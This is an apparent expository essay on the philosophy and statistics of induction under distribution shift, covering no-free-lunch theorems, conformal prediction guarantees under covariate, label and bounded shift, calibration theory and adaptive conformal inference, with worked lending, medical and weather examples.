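David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the original no-free-lunch theorems for learning from examples in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the idea with someone who predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, using only how it tasted on the earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. This holds both for a rule that expects the oatmeal to be the same as the day before and for one that expects the opposite. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error rate of one half.

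The theorem itself concerns classification. Each case has an input x, from a finite or countable set, and one of two labels. An algorithm A receives n labelled cases, drawn independently from a single distribution, and then has to label inputs that were not among them. The inputs may have any distribution. Let p(x) be the chance that a case with input x has label 1, and suppose that each p(x) is itself an independent random number, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. Then for every algorithm A,

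E[error rate of A on inputs outside the training data] = 1/2,

where the average runs over all the possible functions p and all the training samples. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Modellers often use cross-validation, which means choosing the method that does best on held-out data. On Wolpert's reading, they have no more formal justification for this than for choosing the method that does worst.

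This conclusion depends on averaging over all possible worlds with equal weight. If every p(x) is independent of the rest, a lender learns nothing about 41-year-old applicants from the records of 40-year-olds. One early critique described such a world as a random universe in which learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert needed to justify the equal weighting and never did.

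The estimated risk for the machine with 1,000 clean runs depends heavily on the assumption. Laplace's rule, which gives equal weight to every possible failure probability, puts the risk on the next run at 0.1%. If every possible sequence of successes and failures has equal weight instead, the risk is 50%, and it would still be 50% after a million clean runs. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has pointed out that giving every sequence equal weight amounts to complete certainty that the long-run frequency is one half, even though both assumptions can look like neutral expressions of ignorance.

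The theorem also counts errors, and it need not hold for other ways of scoring a forecast, such as squared error, the usual score for risk estimates. In the theorem's average world, the label of an unseen input is a fair coin toss, so an estimate f has an expected squared error of 0.25 + (f − 0.5)². Methods are therefore no longer equivalent, but the best one ignores the data and always answers one half, which gives an expected error of 0.25.

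A weaker result, which needs no averaging, is that every algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, the training sample covers at most half of the possible inputs. For some distribution, the algorithm then has an expected error of at least one quarter, though another algorithm would make no errors. In 1963, Hilary Putnam proved a related result for predicting sequences. The simplest construction takes any computable rule for predicting the next symbol and builds a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of the rule's prediction. A second program can predict this sequence perfectly by running the rule and reversing its answer.

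### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no method can succeed on data alone in every situation where success is possible. They reply that many standard algorithms require a model as well as data. The model is a set of hypotheses that the modeller is willing to consider, and one can ask whether an algorithm makes good use of whatever model it receives.

Empirical risk minimisation takes a set F of possible classifiers and picks the one that made the fewest errors on n past cases. If all cases come independently from one distribution, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best classifier in F by at most √(ln|F|/(2n)), where |F| is the number of classifiers. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 past loans, the difference is at most 1.9 percentage points. An algorithm that picked the classifier with the most past errors would have an expected error rate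 within the same margin of the worst classifier's. The modeller therefore has a reason to prefer empirical risk minimisation whenever F contains a useful classifier. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because, in the theorem's average world, F contains no useful classifier. When the bound is small, the best and worst classifiers in F both have error rates close to one half in that world.

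The guarantee stops applying at a structural break. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the assumption of independent cases from one distribution can be relaxed to stationarity, but not much further. Stationarity allows cases to depend on one another as long as the overall pattern does not change with time. If the default rate of salaried borrowers rises from 1% to 4%, the lender's classifier may do badly on this year's loans even though it is nearly the best possible for last year's.

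The lender could offer evidence that the economy is stable, but that evidence would depend on earlier inductions with their own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this threatens an endless regress. They add that people did not reach most of these earlier assumptions by running a learning algorithm, so the regress soon stops being about machine learning and becomes Hume's original problem. With neural networks, even the relative justification is harder to state. A large network can represent almost any continuous function, so the choice of network expresses little of what the modeller assumes. Much depends on which functions the training procedure tends to find.

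### Reichenbach's vindication

Hans Reichenbach tried to defend induction without claiming that it will work. Suppose someone wants to know the long-run frequency of an event. If the observed frequency never converges to a limit, no method can find one. If it does converge, a person who always uses the observed frequency as the estimate will eventually come within any chosen margin of the limit and stay there, by the definition of a limit. So a person who uses induction will succeed if success is possible, and loses nothing if it isn't. This argument does not assume that nature is uniform, so it avoids the circularity Hume identified.

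According to Salmon in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, Reichenbach believed he had solved Hume's problem, but most other philosophers were not persuaded. One difficulty is that many other rules converge on the same limit. A rule that adds 100/n to the observed frequency after n trials would put the machine's risk at 10% after 1,000 clean runs, but its estimates would still converge on the same limit as the observed frequency. Chart, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, considers the waiting time the main problem, since nobody knows how long convergence will take.

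Suppose the machine's chance of failure jumps to 5% after its 1,000 clean runs and stays there. The observed frequency will converge on 5%, as Reichenbach's argument requires. But it will be only about 2.5% after another 1,000 runs, and it won't reach 4.5% until roughly 9,000 runs after the jump, with 450 failures. An estimate that used only the latest 100 runs would catch up much sooner. But Reichenbach's argument doesn't support that method, because an estimate from so few runs keeps fluctuating and never settles on the limit.

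If breaks continue, the observed frequency of failure may never settle to a limit. Suppose the chance of failure alternates between 1% and 5%, and each period is ten times as long as the one before. The observed frequency then swings between about 1.4% and 4.6% forever. Even if a limit existed, it would offer little protection, because it does not depend on any finite stretch of the sequence. The machine could fail on each of its next thousand runs without changing its long-run frequency of failure.

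### Schurz's meta-induction

Schurz applies induction to methods of prediction rather than directly to events. His meta-inductivist watches a finite number of competing methods and predicts a weighted average of their forecasts, giving more weight to those that have done better so far. Suppose there are m methods and n rounds, with n known in advance, and the loss on each round lies between 0 and 1. For squared error and similar measures, suitable weights keep the meta-inductivist's average loss within √(ln m/(2n)) of the best method's.

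This is the same expression as the bound for empirical risk minimisation, but it holds for every possible sequence of events, however many breaks there are. It would hold even if one of the competitors were a fortune-teller whose forecasts were always right, because the meta-inductivist would learn to follow her. Schurz therefore claims that meta-induction is optimal among the available methods, but not that any of them will succeed. He then argues that the meta-inductivist has a reason to rely on ordinary induction now, because it has had the best record so far. He argues that this appeal to past success is not circular, because the case for following the most successful method does not assume that nature is uniform.

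The guarantee applies to the average loss over all rounds, but a break can concentrate the losses in a few of them. With ten methods and 10,000 rounds, the meta-inductivist's total loss can exceed the best method's by about 107, where 1 is the largest possible loss on a single round. All of that excess could come just after a break, while the meta-inductivist still gives most of the weight to a method that did well in calm conditions. The guarantee for forecasters who stay calibrated on any sequence also covers averages but not single cases.

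Meta-induction also can't produce a forecast outside the range of its methods' forecasts. If ten methods all put the chance of failure at 0.1%, so does any weighted average of them, even if the true chance has risen to 10%. An average of mortgage models that all left out a nationwide fall in house prices would also have left it out.

### Assumptions about particular cases

Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and John Norton object to Hume's premise that every induction depends on one general principle. Sober argues that although every induction needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as every loan has a borrower but no one person took out all the loans. Okasha similarly denies that any universal rule can turn data directly into beliefs, though he accepts Bayesian updating, because its results also depend on what a person believed beforehand.

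In Norton's account, facts about a particular subject support inductions about that subject. A few samples of bismuth that melt at the same temperature support the conclusion that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. An argument of the same form does not work for wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

A forecaster who takes this view asks what has kept a frequency stable. Salaried borrowers may have defaulted at only 1% because their employers gave them steady hours. If a large employer announces cuts, the lender has a reason to doubt the 1% estimate before defaults rise. Likewise, the CDO specialists who simulated defaults on the underlying mortgages were checking the assumption that BBB tranches would seldom fail together. Bartlett also had a reason to try xenon, despite its long record of not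 reacting. He had found that platinum hexafluoride could remove an electron from an oxygen molecule, and he knew that removing one from xenon takes almost the same energy.

But the lender knows from experience that steady hours matter, and Bartlett's figures came from earlier experiments, so these assumptions depend on further inductions. Sober emphasises this himself. Okasha thinks such a regress is less troubling than basing all induction on one enormous, untestable assumption about the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter, but they agree that the local view is closer to how researchers actually justify their conclusions.

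Checking the assumption behind an estimate is worthwhile for a forecaster if that assumption has better support than the estimate itself. The lender may have decades of employment records from several recessions but only a few years of default records, so it is worth checking employment. But a forecaster can't check an assumption that nobody has identified. In the earlier example, a government decree suspended the lender's loans for a year, and the lender had never written down its assumption that borrowers would remain legally obliged to pay.

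## Guarantees that need a known kind or size of change

On the local view of induction, a forecaster needs only an assumption about the case at hand. Statisticians have proved theorems about distribution shift from several such assumptions. If the forecaster can state what kind of change has occurred, or how large it can be, the theorems give a guarantee that holds for any model. These assumptions are much weaker than exchangeability, and forecasters often know enough to make them. A lender that opens an online channel knows that its mix of borrowers will change, and it can count the new applicants long before any of them default. A doctor may know that flu is becoming more common while its symptoms stay the same.

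### Reweighting past cases when the inputs change

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal prediction to a change in the mix of inputs. The basic method counts every past error once. Weighted conformal prediction instead gives each past case a weight,

w(x) = probability of input x among new cases ÷ probability of x among old cases,

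so that types of case that have become more common count for more. The new case has a weight too, and because nobody knows its error yet, the method treats that error as infinitely large. For 90% coverage, the margin is the smallest past error such that errors up to that size carry at least 90% of the total weight. If the weights are right and the relation of outcome to input has not changed, coverage is at least 90%, as it was under exchangeability.

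When the lender's borrowers go from 80% salaried to 50%, each past salaried borrower gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each self-employed one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Suppose the 99 held-out borrowers were 79 salaried and 20 self-employed, and the old margin of 6,000 dollars covered the errors for 76 of the salaried and 14 of the self-employed. For a new self-employed applicant, those 90 errors make up only 81% of the total weight. The lender must widen the margin until it covers 17 or 18 of the 20 self-employed errors.

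Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise, with five inputs such as frequency and angle of attack. They resampled the test cases so that two inputs had a different distribution, and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits. With a 90% target, ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

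In practice, nobody knows the true weights, but a modeller can estimate them by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the samples of old and new inputs are equally large and the classifier gives an input a 75% chance of being new, its weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage in the airfoil test, though that data set had only five input variables.

Reweighting also leaves the forecaster with less usable data. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of past cases as (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 63 for the lender's 99 borrowers. In the airfoil test, coverage varied across splits about as much as it did for an unweighted method that used only the effective number of cases.

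The method needs the new inputs to be of kinds that also occurred in the old data. If the online channel attracts students and the lender has never lent to one, the old probability of a student is zero and a student's weight is infinite. With the true weights, the method would at least fail safely, because for a 90% target it returns an interval containing every possible income whenever the new case's weight exceeds one ninth of the past cases' combined weight. Estimated weights are less safe, because the classifier has no old students to learn from and may mistakenly give a student a moderate weight.

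Overlap between old and new inputs is harder to secure when there are more kinds of input. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner proved that the number of cases a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the old and new distributions are related. Most of these cases can be new and unlabelled, and such cases are often cheap to collect. But they can't confirm that each kind of input still leads to the same outcomes as before, which covariate shift also assumes.

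### Correcting for new outcome frequencies

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, worked out the corresponding correction for label shift. They consider this kind of shift plausible in medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. Their correction weights each past case by the new frequency of its outcome y divided by the old frequency.

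A forecaster can infer the new frequencies from unlabelled cases, without new diagnoses. Suppose a screening model flags 90% of patients with flu and 10% of other patients, and this month it flags 26% of all patients. If a share q of patients now has flu, then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.26, so q = 20%. If 5% of patients had flu in the old data, past flu cases get a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4 and the others get 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. Bayes' rule then changes an old estimate p to 4p/(4p + 0.84(1 − p)), which raises a 30% risk of flu to 67%.

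This calculation depends on the symptoms staying the same. If a new strain is milder and the model flags only 60% of flu patients, the same 26% of flags means that 32% of patients have flu, but the hospital would still calculate 20%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a way to build prediction sets without weights. The forecaster sets a separate threshold for each possible outcome, using only past cases with that outcome. Under label shift, the cases within each outcome remain exchangeable, so a 90% guarantee holds separately for flu patients and for other patients, and therefore for any mixture of the two. The sets tend to be larger, and the forecaster needs enough past cases of every outcome.

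Guarantees for probabilities are harder to get. According to Podkopaev and Ramdas, *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) showed that a calibration guarantee for yes-or-no outcomes can hold for every distribution only if the forecaster groups the estimates into bins. Gupta and colleagues also proposed a way to recalibrate under covariate shift. For label shift, Podkopaev and Ramdas apply the Bayes correction to the observed frequency in each bin. They prove that the calibration error after the shift is at most 2κ times the old error, plus a term for errors in the weights, where κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest. In the flu example κ is 4.75, so even with perfect weights the bound allows the new error to be 9.5 times the old one.

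### When only the size of the change is known

A forecaster who doesn't know the kind of change may still have reason to think it is small. The usual measure of size is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same case. When the default rate among the lender's salaried borrowers, who make up 80% of the total, rises from 1% to 4%, the distance between the distributions of old and new loans is 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024.

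Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, used this measure to show how much coverage a change can cost. The forecaster chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each past case in advance, without looking at the data, and the new case gets a weight of 1. If the cases are independent, then

coverage ≥ nominal level − 2 × Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between past case i and the new case, and w̃ᵢ is the share of the total weight that case i holds. If there has been no change, every dᵢ is zero and the full guarantee returns, whatever weights the forecaster chose.

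The proof extends the idea of shuffling cards. A case is strange if its error exceeds the 95% margin computed from the whole weighted list, including the new case, so strange cases never hold more than 5% of the weight. We pick a place in the list at random, with probability equal to its share of the weight, and swap the case there with the new one. If the prediction interval misses the new outcome, the new case is strange in the place it has moved to. If swapping didn't change the distribution of the list, the chance of finding a strange case in the chosen place would be at most 5%. A swap with case i can raise that chance by at most the total variation distance between the original list and the swapped one, which is at most 2dᵢ because the swap moves two cases. Averaging over the random choice of place gives the bound.

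Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 past cases, wants 95% coverage, and knows that every case from before a structural break is at a distance of 0.15 from the new one. If all the cases predated the break, coverage could fall by up to 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. If 900 predate it and all 1,000 have equal weight, coverage falls by at most 0.30 × 900/1,001, or about 0.27, so the guaranteed coverage is about 68%. If the forecaster gives the newest 100 cases a weight of 1 and the rest 0, the guarantee returns to 95%, but the margin is less stable because it depends on 100 errors instead of 1,000. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 cases from after the break.

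Just after the break, all 1,000 cases are old, and equal weights guarantee only 65% coverage. Reducing the weights hardly helps, because a finite interval requires past cases to hold at least 95% of the total weight, which limits the guarantee to 0.95 − 0.95 × 0.30, or 66.5%. Setting all the weights to zero would remove the loss of coverage, but the interval would then contain every possible outcome.

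The bound is looser than necessary if the old cases all came from a single distribution. They would then be exchangeable with an imaginary new case from that distribution. Replacing the imaginary case with the real one changes the probability of a miss by at most 0.15, so ordinary conformal prediction still covers at least 80%. A forecaster who planned for one miss in twenty could therefore see one in five. Barber and colleagues mention this simpler argument, but it doesn't help when the old cases come from different distributions.

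Guarantees weaken much less when the change is small. If the distance between the old and new distributions is 0.01, coverage falls by at most 2 percentage points, so a forecaster who wants 95% coverage can aim for 97%. Forecasters who don't know when a break occurred can give older cases less weight. If each case has 99% of the weight of the next newer one, then k cases after a break the loss of coverage is at most 0.99^k, however large the break was. This limit is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300.

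Barber and colleagues tested fading weights on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target of 90% coverage. Ordinary intervals covered 85.2% of cases and weighted ones covered 89.0%. They also used 1,119 American counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic presidential vote had changed in 1,957 other counties. Ordinary intervals covered 74.3% of these. Giving more weight to demographically similar counties raised coverage to 82.0%, still well short of the 90% target.

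A small distance is much less reassuring for rare events, because the loss adds to the permitted miss rate. At a distance of 0.01, a prediction set that should miss 0.1% of cases could miss 2.1%, 21 times as many. The distance can also be only 0.01 when a catastrophe that never happened under the old conditions strikes 1% of cases under the new ones. Barber and colleagues acknowledge the problem with low miss rates and prove an alternative bound that multiplies the miss rate instead of adding to it, but it requires stronger assumptions.

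Researchers have derived similar limits for a classifier's error rate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers trained in one setting and used in another. The lecture slides by Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, give a version of their bound in which the new error rate is at most the sum of these terms:

- the lowest error rate that any available classifier achieves on old cases
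- a sampling term that shrinks as the number of old cases grows
- the average gap between the old and new probabilities of the outcome, given the inputs
- the total variation distance between old and new inputs

Suppose the lender predicts that everyone will repay, which was wrong for 2% of its old borrowers. The share of borrowers who are salaried then falls from 80% to 50%, and their default rate rises from 1% to 4%. Without the sampling term, the bound is 2% + 2.4% + 30% = 34.4%, while the actual error rate is 5%. The lender could measure the 30% from new applications alone, but it would need to know which new borrowers defaulted to calculate the 2.4%.

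### Two worlds with the same data

Without an assumption that links the old conditions to the new ones, even unlimited old data and unlimited unlabelled new inputs are not enough for a useful guarantee. In their July 2026 preprint *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues prove this for coverage of each class separately. In medical diagnosis, for example, a 90% target means that the prediction sets must include each diagnosis for 90% of the patients who have it. The proof constructs two possible worlds with the same labelled old data and the same unlabelled new inputs.

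Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and 10% of the new scans show a faint haze that the old ones never had. The hospital's model rates hazy scans as a poor match for a certain lung disease. In one possible case, the haze is a harmless artefact, and the 5% of patients who have the disease all have clear scans. In the other, the haze is a sign of the disease, and every patient with a hazy scan has it, in addition to the same 5% with clear scans.

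If the haze is a sign of disease, two thirds of the sick patients have hazy scans. The hospital may miss at most 10% of all sick patients, so it may leave the disease out of the prediction set for at most 15% of the hazy scans and must include it for the other 85%. The hospital can't tell whether the haze is harmless, so it must do the same if it is. In that case, 8.5% of all its prediction sets name a disease that the patient does not have. Any rule that keeps to the 10% limit in both cases will therefore include the disease unnecessarily when the haze is harmless. With more scans, the hospital could only estimate the share of hazy ones more precisely. A randomised rule would face the same trade-off, because it would also treat the scans the same way in both cases.

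Reweighting the old data can't solve this problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes learning tasks that look the same in the available inputs, even though reweighting greatly improves the results in one and makes them much worse in another.

Han and colleagues say their result does not affect the guarantees for covariate shift and label shift, because assuming either kind of shift rules out some of the possible worlds. If a few of the old scans had been hazy, and the hospital could assume that haze still meant the same thing, it could tell from the old diagnoses which world it was in.

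Their experiments show that the effects of real shifts vary widely. They trained a model to recognise 60 human actions and tested it on new people, with a coverage target of 90%. Average coverage was 88.1%, but the weakest tenth of the classes averaged only 73.5%. Setting a separate threshold for each class from the old data raised that figure to 81.0%. On a different data set recorded with another sensor, average coverage fell to about 50%, and coverage for the worst class was zero. Separate thresholds made almost no difference there, and it was impossible to tell beforehand from the old thresholds whether they would work.

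### The cost in target labels

The hospital could learn which of the two worlds it was in from one diagnosed patient with a hazy scan. Most real alternatives are more alike, so distinguishing them takes more labels. Han and colleagues show that with K classes, the number of target labels per class must grow in proportion to (log K)/ε², where ε is the permitted error in each class's threshold. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as many labels. Their procedure achieves this rate when the score distributions are well behaved near the threshold, and they prove that no procedure that fixes equal numbers of labels per class in advance can do better in the worst case.

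They also calculate the smallest number of labels that gives a finite threshold. With m labelled cases from a class, the highest threshold the data can support is the largest of the m scores. For continuous scores, the chance that this threshold is too low for 90% coverage is 0.9^m. For 95% confidence in all 60 classes at once, the procedure allows each class a failure chance of 0.05/120, which requires 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total.

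At that minimum, the sets are still much larger than they need to be. Ordinary conformal prediction, applied to each class separately using target labels, needs only nine labels per class for a finite 90% threshold, but it doesn't give high confidence for all the classes together. In the 60-action test, the procedure with the stronger guarantee produced sets 4.4 times as large as the ordinary ones with 79 labels per class, and 2.25 times as large with 149. Using a few target labels can also be worse than using none. With 19 labels per class, ordinary thresholds covered 75.7% of cases in the weakest tenth of classes, while thresholds from the old data covered 79.3%. The ordinary thresholds needed about 42 target labels per class to match the coverage of the old ones.

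Labels are much harder to collect for rare outcomes, because nobody can request examples of something that seldom happens. If a class makes up one case in 1,000, a forecaster who labels cases as they arrive must label about 74,000 on average to find 74 from that class. If the outcome has never happened, the event the forecaster wants to prepare for would have to occur 74 times to supply those labels.

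### Evidence for a limit on the change

A forecaster has no target labels on the first day after a break, so protection on that day requires knowing a limit on the size of the change before it happens. Barber and colleagues think that rough knowledge, such as knowing that a process drifts slowly, is often enough for choosing weights. They add that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions when the new case comes from a distribution unlike anything in the old data. They consider it an important open question whether a forecaster can tell from the data that coverage is likely to hold.

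Past changes are the most obvious evidence of how large the next one might be. The lender could measure how far the distribution of its errors moved from each year to the next. If it has 19 such changes and the next is exchangeable with them, the chance that the next change will be the largest so far is at most 5%. This applies the conformal method to changes instead of loans, but with far less data, since a year of lending produces thousands of loans and only one change. Reducing the 5% to 1% would take 99 yearly changes.

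The failures before 2008 show how large the limit on the distance between distributions would have had to be. That distance is at least as large as the change in the probability of any single event. The rate of VaR breaches at the worst-hit bank in O'Brien and Szerszen's study therefore suggests a distance of at least 0.09 between the conditions its model described and those it faced in the crisis. For BBB-rated mortgage securities, the gap between assumed and actual defaults suggests a distance of at least 0.55. A limit of 0.15 might have seemed cautious in 2006 but would have been far too small for these securities.

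A forecaster can better justify a limit on the size of a change when the limit comes from a decision rather than from past data. Suppose the lender caps its online channel at 10% of new loans, and the other 90% go to the same kinds of borrower under the same conditions as before. The distance between old and new loans is then at most 0.10, however the online borrowers behave. The lender therefore knows before it makes the first online loan that the 95% income intervals will still cover at least 85% of all new borrowers. But this guarantee is an average over all borrowers, and it would hold even if the intervals missed every online borrower. It would no longer apply if a recession, whose effects the lender can't cap, also changed the incomes of the other 90%.

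## Guarantees over the long run with no assumption about the change

A forecaster who knows no limit on the next change can still have a guarantee about the average over many cases, though not about the next case. Schurz's meta-induction has a guarantee of this kind. Similar theorems for calibration and coverage hold for every possible sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary to make the forecaster fail.

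### A forecaster certain of her own calibration

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible sequence of events, and updates it as the outcomes arrive. She is coherent if her probabilities obey the usual rules. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated. Suppose she forecasts rain every day and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Under her own prior, the probability is one that, in the long run, it will rain on 30% of the days for which she forecasts 30%, and likewise for her other forecasts.

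Dawid thought this result had "destructive implications for the theory of coherence". A sensible person would admit that her forecasts might be badly calibrated, but a coherent Bayesian has to give that possibility a probability of zero. Suppose the lender is certain that salaried borrowers default independently at a rate of 1%. If the true rate rises to 4% and stays there, the lender will go on estimating 1% forever, a failure to which its prior gave zero probability. With a broader prior, the lender would learn the new rate, but any such prior still fails on some other sequences.

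Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no prior avoids the problem. A simple construction, similar to Putnam's for sequence prediction, defeats any fixed forecasting rule. An adversary works out each forecast in advance, then makes it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so the forecasts are miscalibrated.

Laplace's rule of succession, for example, would forecast 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and so on against this adversary, while the weather alternated between dry and wet. The forecasts approach the correct long-run frequency of one half, but it rains every time the forecast is below 50% and never when it is exactly 50%. This is consistent with Dawid's theorem because the prior behind Laplace's rule gives probability zero to weather that alternates forever.

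### Why tossing a coin helps

To prevent calibration, the adversary has to know the next forecast. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence.

Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between forecasts of 49% and 50%. The adversary knows about the coin but has to choose the weather before seeing how it lands, so rain will be about equally common on the 49% days and the 50% days. If it rains on half of all days, both forecasts are within about one percentage point of the actual frequency. If the adversary makes it rain on 80% of days, both forecasts are too low, and the forecaster can see this in the record and raise them.

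The forecaster can look for two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has so far been too low and the higher one too high, then choose between them at random. Rain would worsen the record of the lower forecast and improve that of the higher one, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right probabilities, these effects nearly cancel on average, whichever weather the adversary picks.

In *Calibration* (2011), Foster and Vohra prove a version of the result without constructing a forecasting method. They treat forecasting as a game between a forecaster and an adversary, in which the forecaster may use only the values 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1. If the adversary had to announce a plan first, including any random choices in it, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value. Those forecasts would be nearly calibrated over enough days.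 The minimax theorem, a standard result about games between two opposed players, implies that a player who may randomise does no worse by committing first. So there must be a random forecasting plan that works even if the adversary announces nothing.

The adversary in these results may know the forecaster's method and the whole history. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual setting, in which only the forecaster's randomisation is hidden. This assumption can fail when people act on a published forecast. Suppose they stay at home whenever the forecast puts the chance of an outbreak at 50% or more, and an outbreak follows if and only if they go out. Outbreaks then occur exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Choosing the forecast by coin toss doesn't help, because people see the result before they act.

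Calibration can also take a long time. If the forecaster needs to be calibrated only to within a fixed margin, the average error beyond that margin can shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T days, and Gupta and Ramdas prove that no faster rate is possible in general. Without a fixed margin, the error shrinks more slowly. The total calibration error is the sum, over all the forecasts used, of the gap between the number of rainy days and the number the forecast implied. Foster and Vohra's original bound on this total grows as T^(2/3), so halving the average error it guarantees takes eight times as many days.

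*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) reports that this exponent was the best known for more than two decades, until other researchers reduced it by an unspecified amount. The paper proves a bound with an explicit exponent of about 0.6629, which reduces the eightfold increase to about 7.8-fold. Ignoring the constants in both bounds, the average error allowed after 10,000 days falls from 4.6 percentage points to 4.5. These are worst-case figures, but a bound that allows an error that large is of little use to someone estimating a 1% risk.

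### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A forecaster can follow Foster and Vohra's method without knowing anything about the weather. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) describes this result as good news because it makes the long-run behaviour of any sequence predictable in a limited sense, but also as bad news because an uninformed meteorologist can imitate an expert.

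In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate the problem with weather that alternates between rain and sunshine. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on every rainy day and 0% on every dry day, and another always gives 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated and differ only in refinement error, the part of squared error that calibration does not measure. Foster and Hart therefore recommend judging expertise by squared error instead of calibration. They also give a procedure that corrects any forecaster's calibration as the outcomes arrive without losing the expertise in the original forecasts.

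A stricter examiner could check calibration on selected days. Suppose the weather alternates between two dry days and two wet ones, and a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. That matches the frequency of rain overall, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days. But it rains on every day that follows two dry ones, so the forecaster fails if the examiner selects only those days. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that even if the examiner adds more selection rules, a forecaster can still be calibrated in the long run on the days selected by each rule in a countable list, which can include every rule a computer could carry out.

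Foster and Vohra explain that, with enough rules of this kind, the forecaster will eventually be able to look back and find the forecasts consistent with the outcomes so far. Even when calibration holds for every rule on the list, it doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will agree with the true probabilities of future events. That stronger property is called merging.

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 from calibration to almost any test. Suppose an examiner passes or fails a forecaster based on a finite number of forecasts and outcomes. To be fair, the test must give anyone who knows the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved that some randomised method then gives a forecaster who knows nothing about these probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing on every possible sequence. The proof again uses the minimax theorem.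 If the adversary announced a random plan, the forecaster could use the probabilities in that plan as forecasts and would have at least a 95% chance of passing, because they would be the true probabilities. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat an unknown test as a random mixture of known ones.

Foster and Vohra review several ways around Sandroni's theorem. One is to use a test that is easy to score but hard to cheat. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that treats a sequence of outcomes as a large number followed by its factors. A forecaster fails by giving a low probability to a correct list of factors when it appears. An ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring such numbers, which no known method can do quickly. Another way around the theorem is to restrict the probabilities that count as possible truths, but this brings back assumptions about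 how the world can change.

Comparing forecasters also helps if one of them is informed. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that a test can then tell that forecaster from an uninformed one within a fixed time. But Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none of them is informed, they can all pass with false forecasts. There may well be no informed forecaster before an unprecedented event. Foster and Vohra also describe a financial version of the problem, in which a fund manager trades derivatives to take on a small chance of a very large loss. Standard measures of performance may look good for years before the loss occurs.

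### Adaptive conformal inference

Prediction sets allow a simpler long-run guarantee. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method, usually called ACI, that widens the set after a miss and narrows it after a hit. ACI replaces the fixed miss rate of ordinary conformal prediction with a working level αₜ, which it updates after each outcome:

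αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is a step size the forecaster chooses. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. If the working level falls below zero, the method issues a set containing every possible outcome, so the next case is a certain hit and the level rises. If the level goes above one, the set is empty, the next case is a certain miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total movement over T rounds is γ times the difference between the target number of misses, αT, and the actual number, so this difference can't grow without limit. Gibbs and Candès obtain

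|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT),

where α₁ is the starting level. Unlike a calibrated forecaster, ACI doesn't need to toss a coin, because it can force a hit or a miss whenever it has to.

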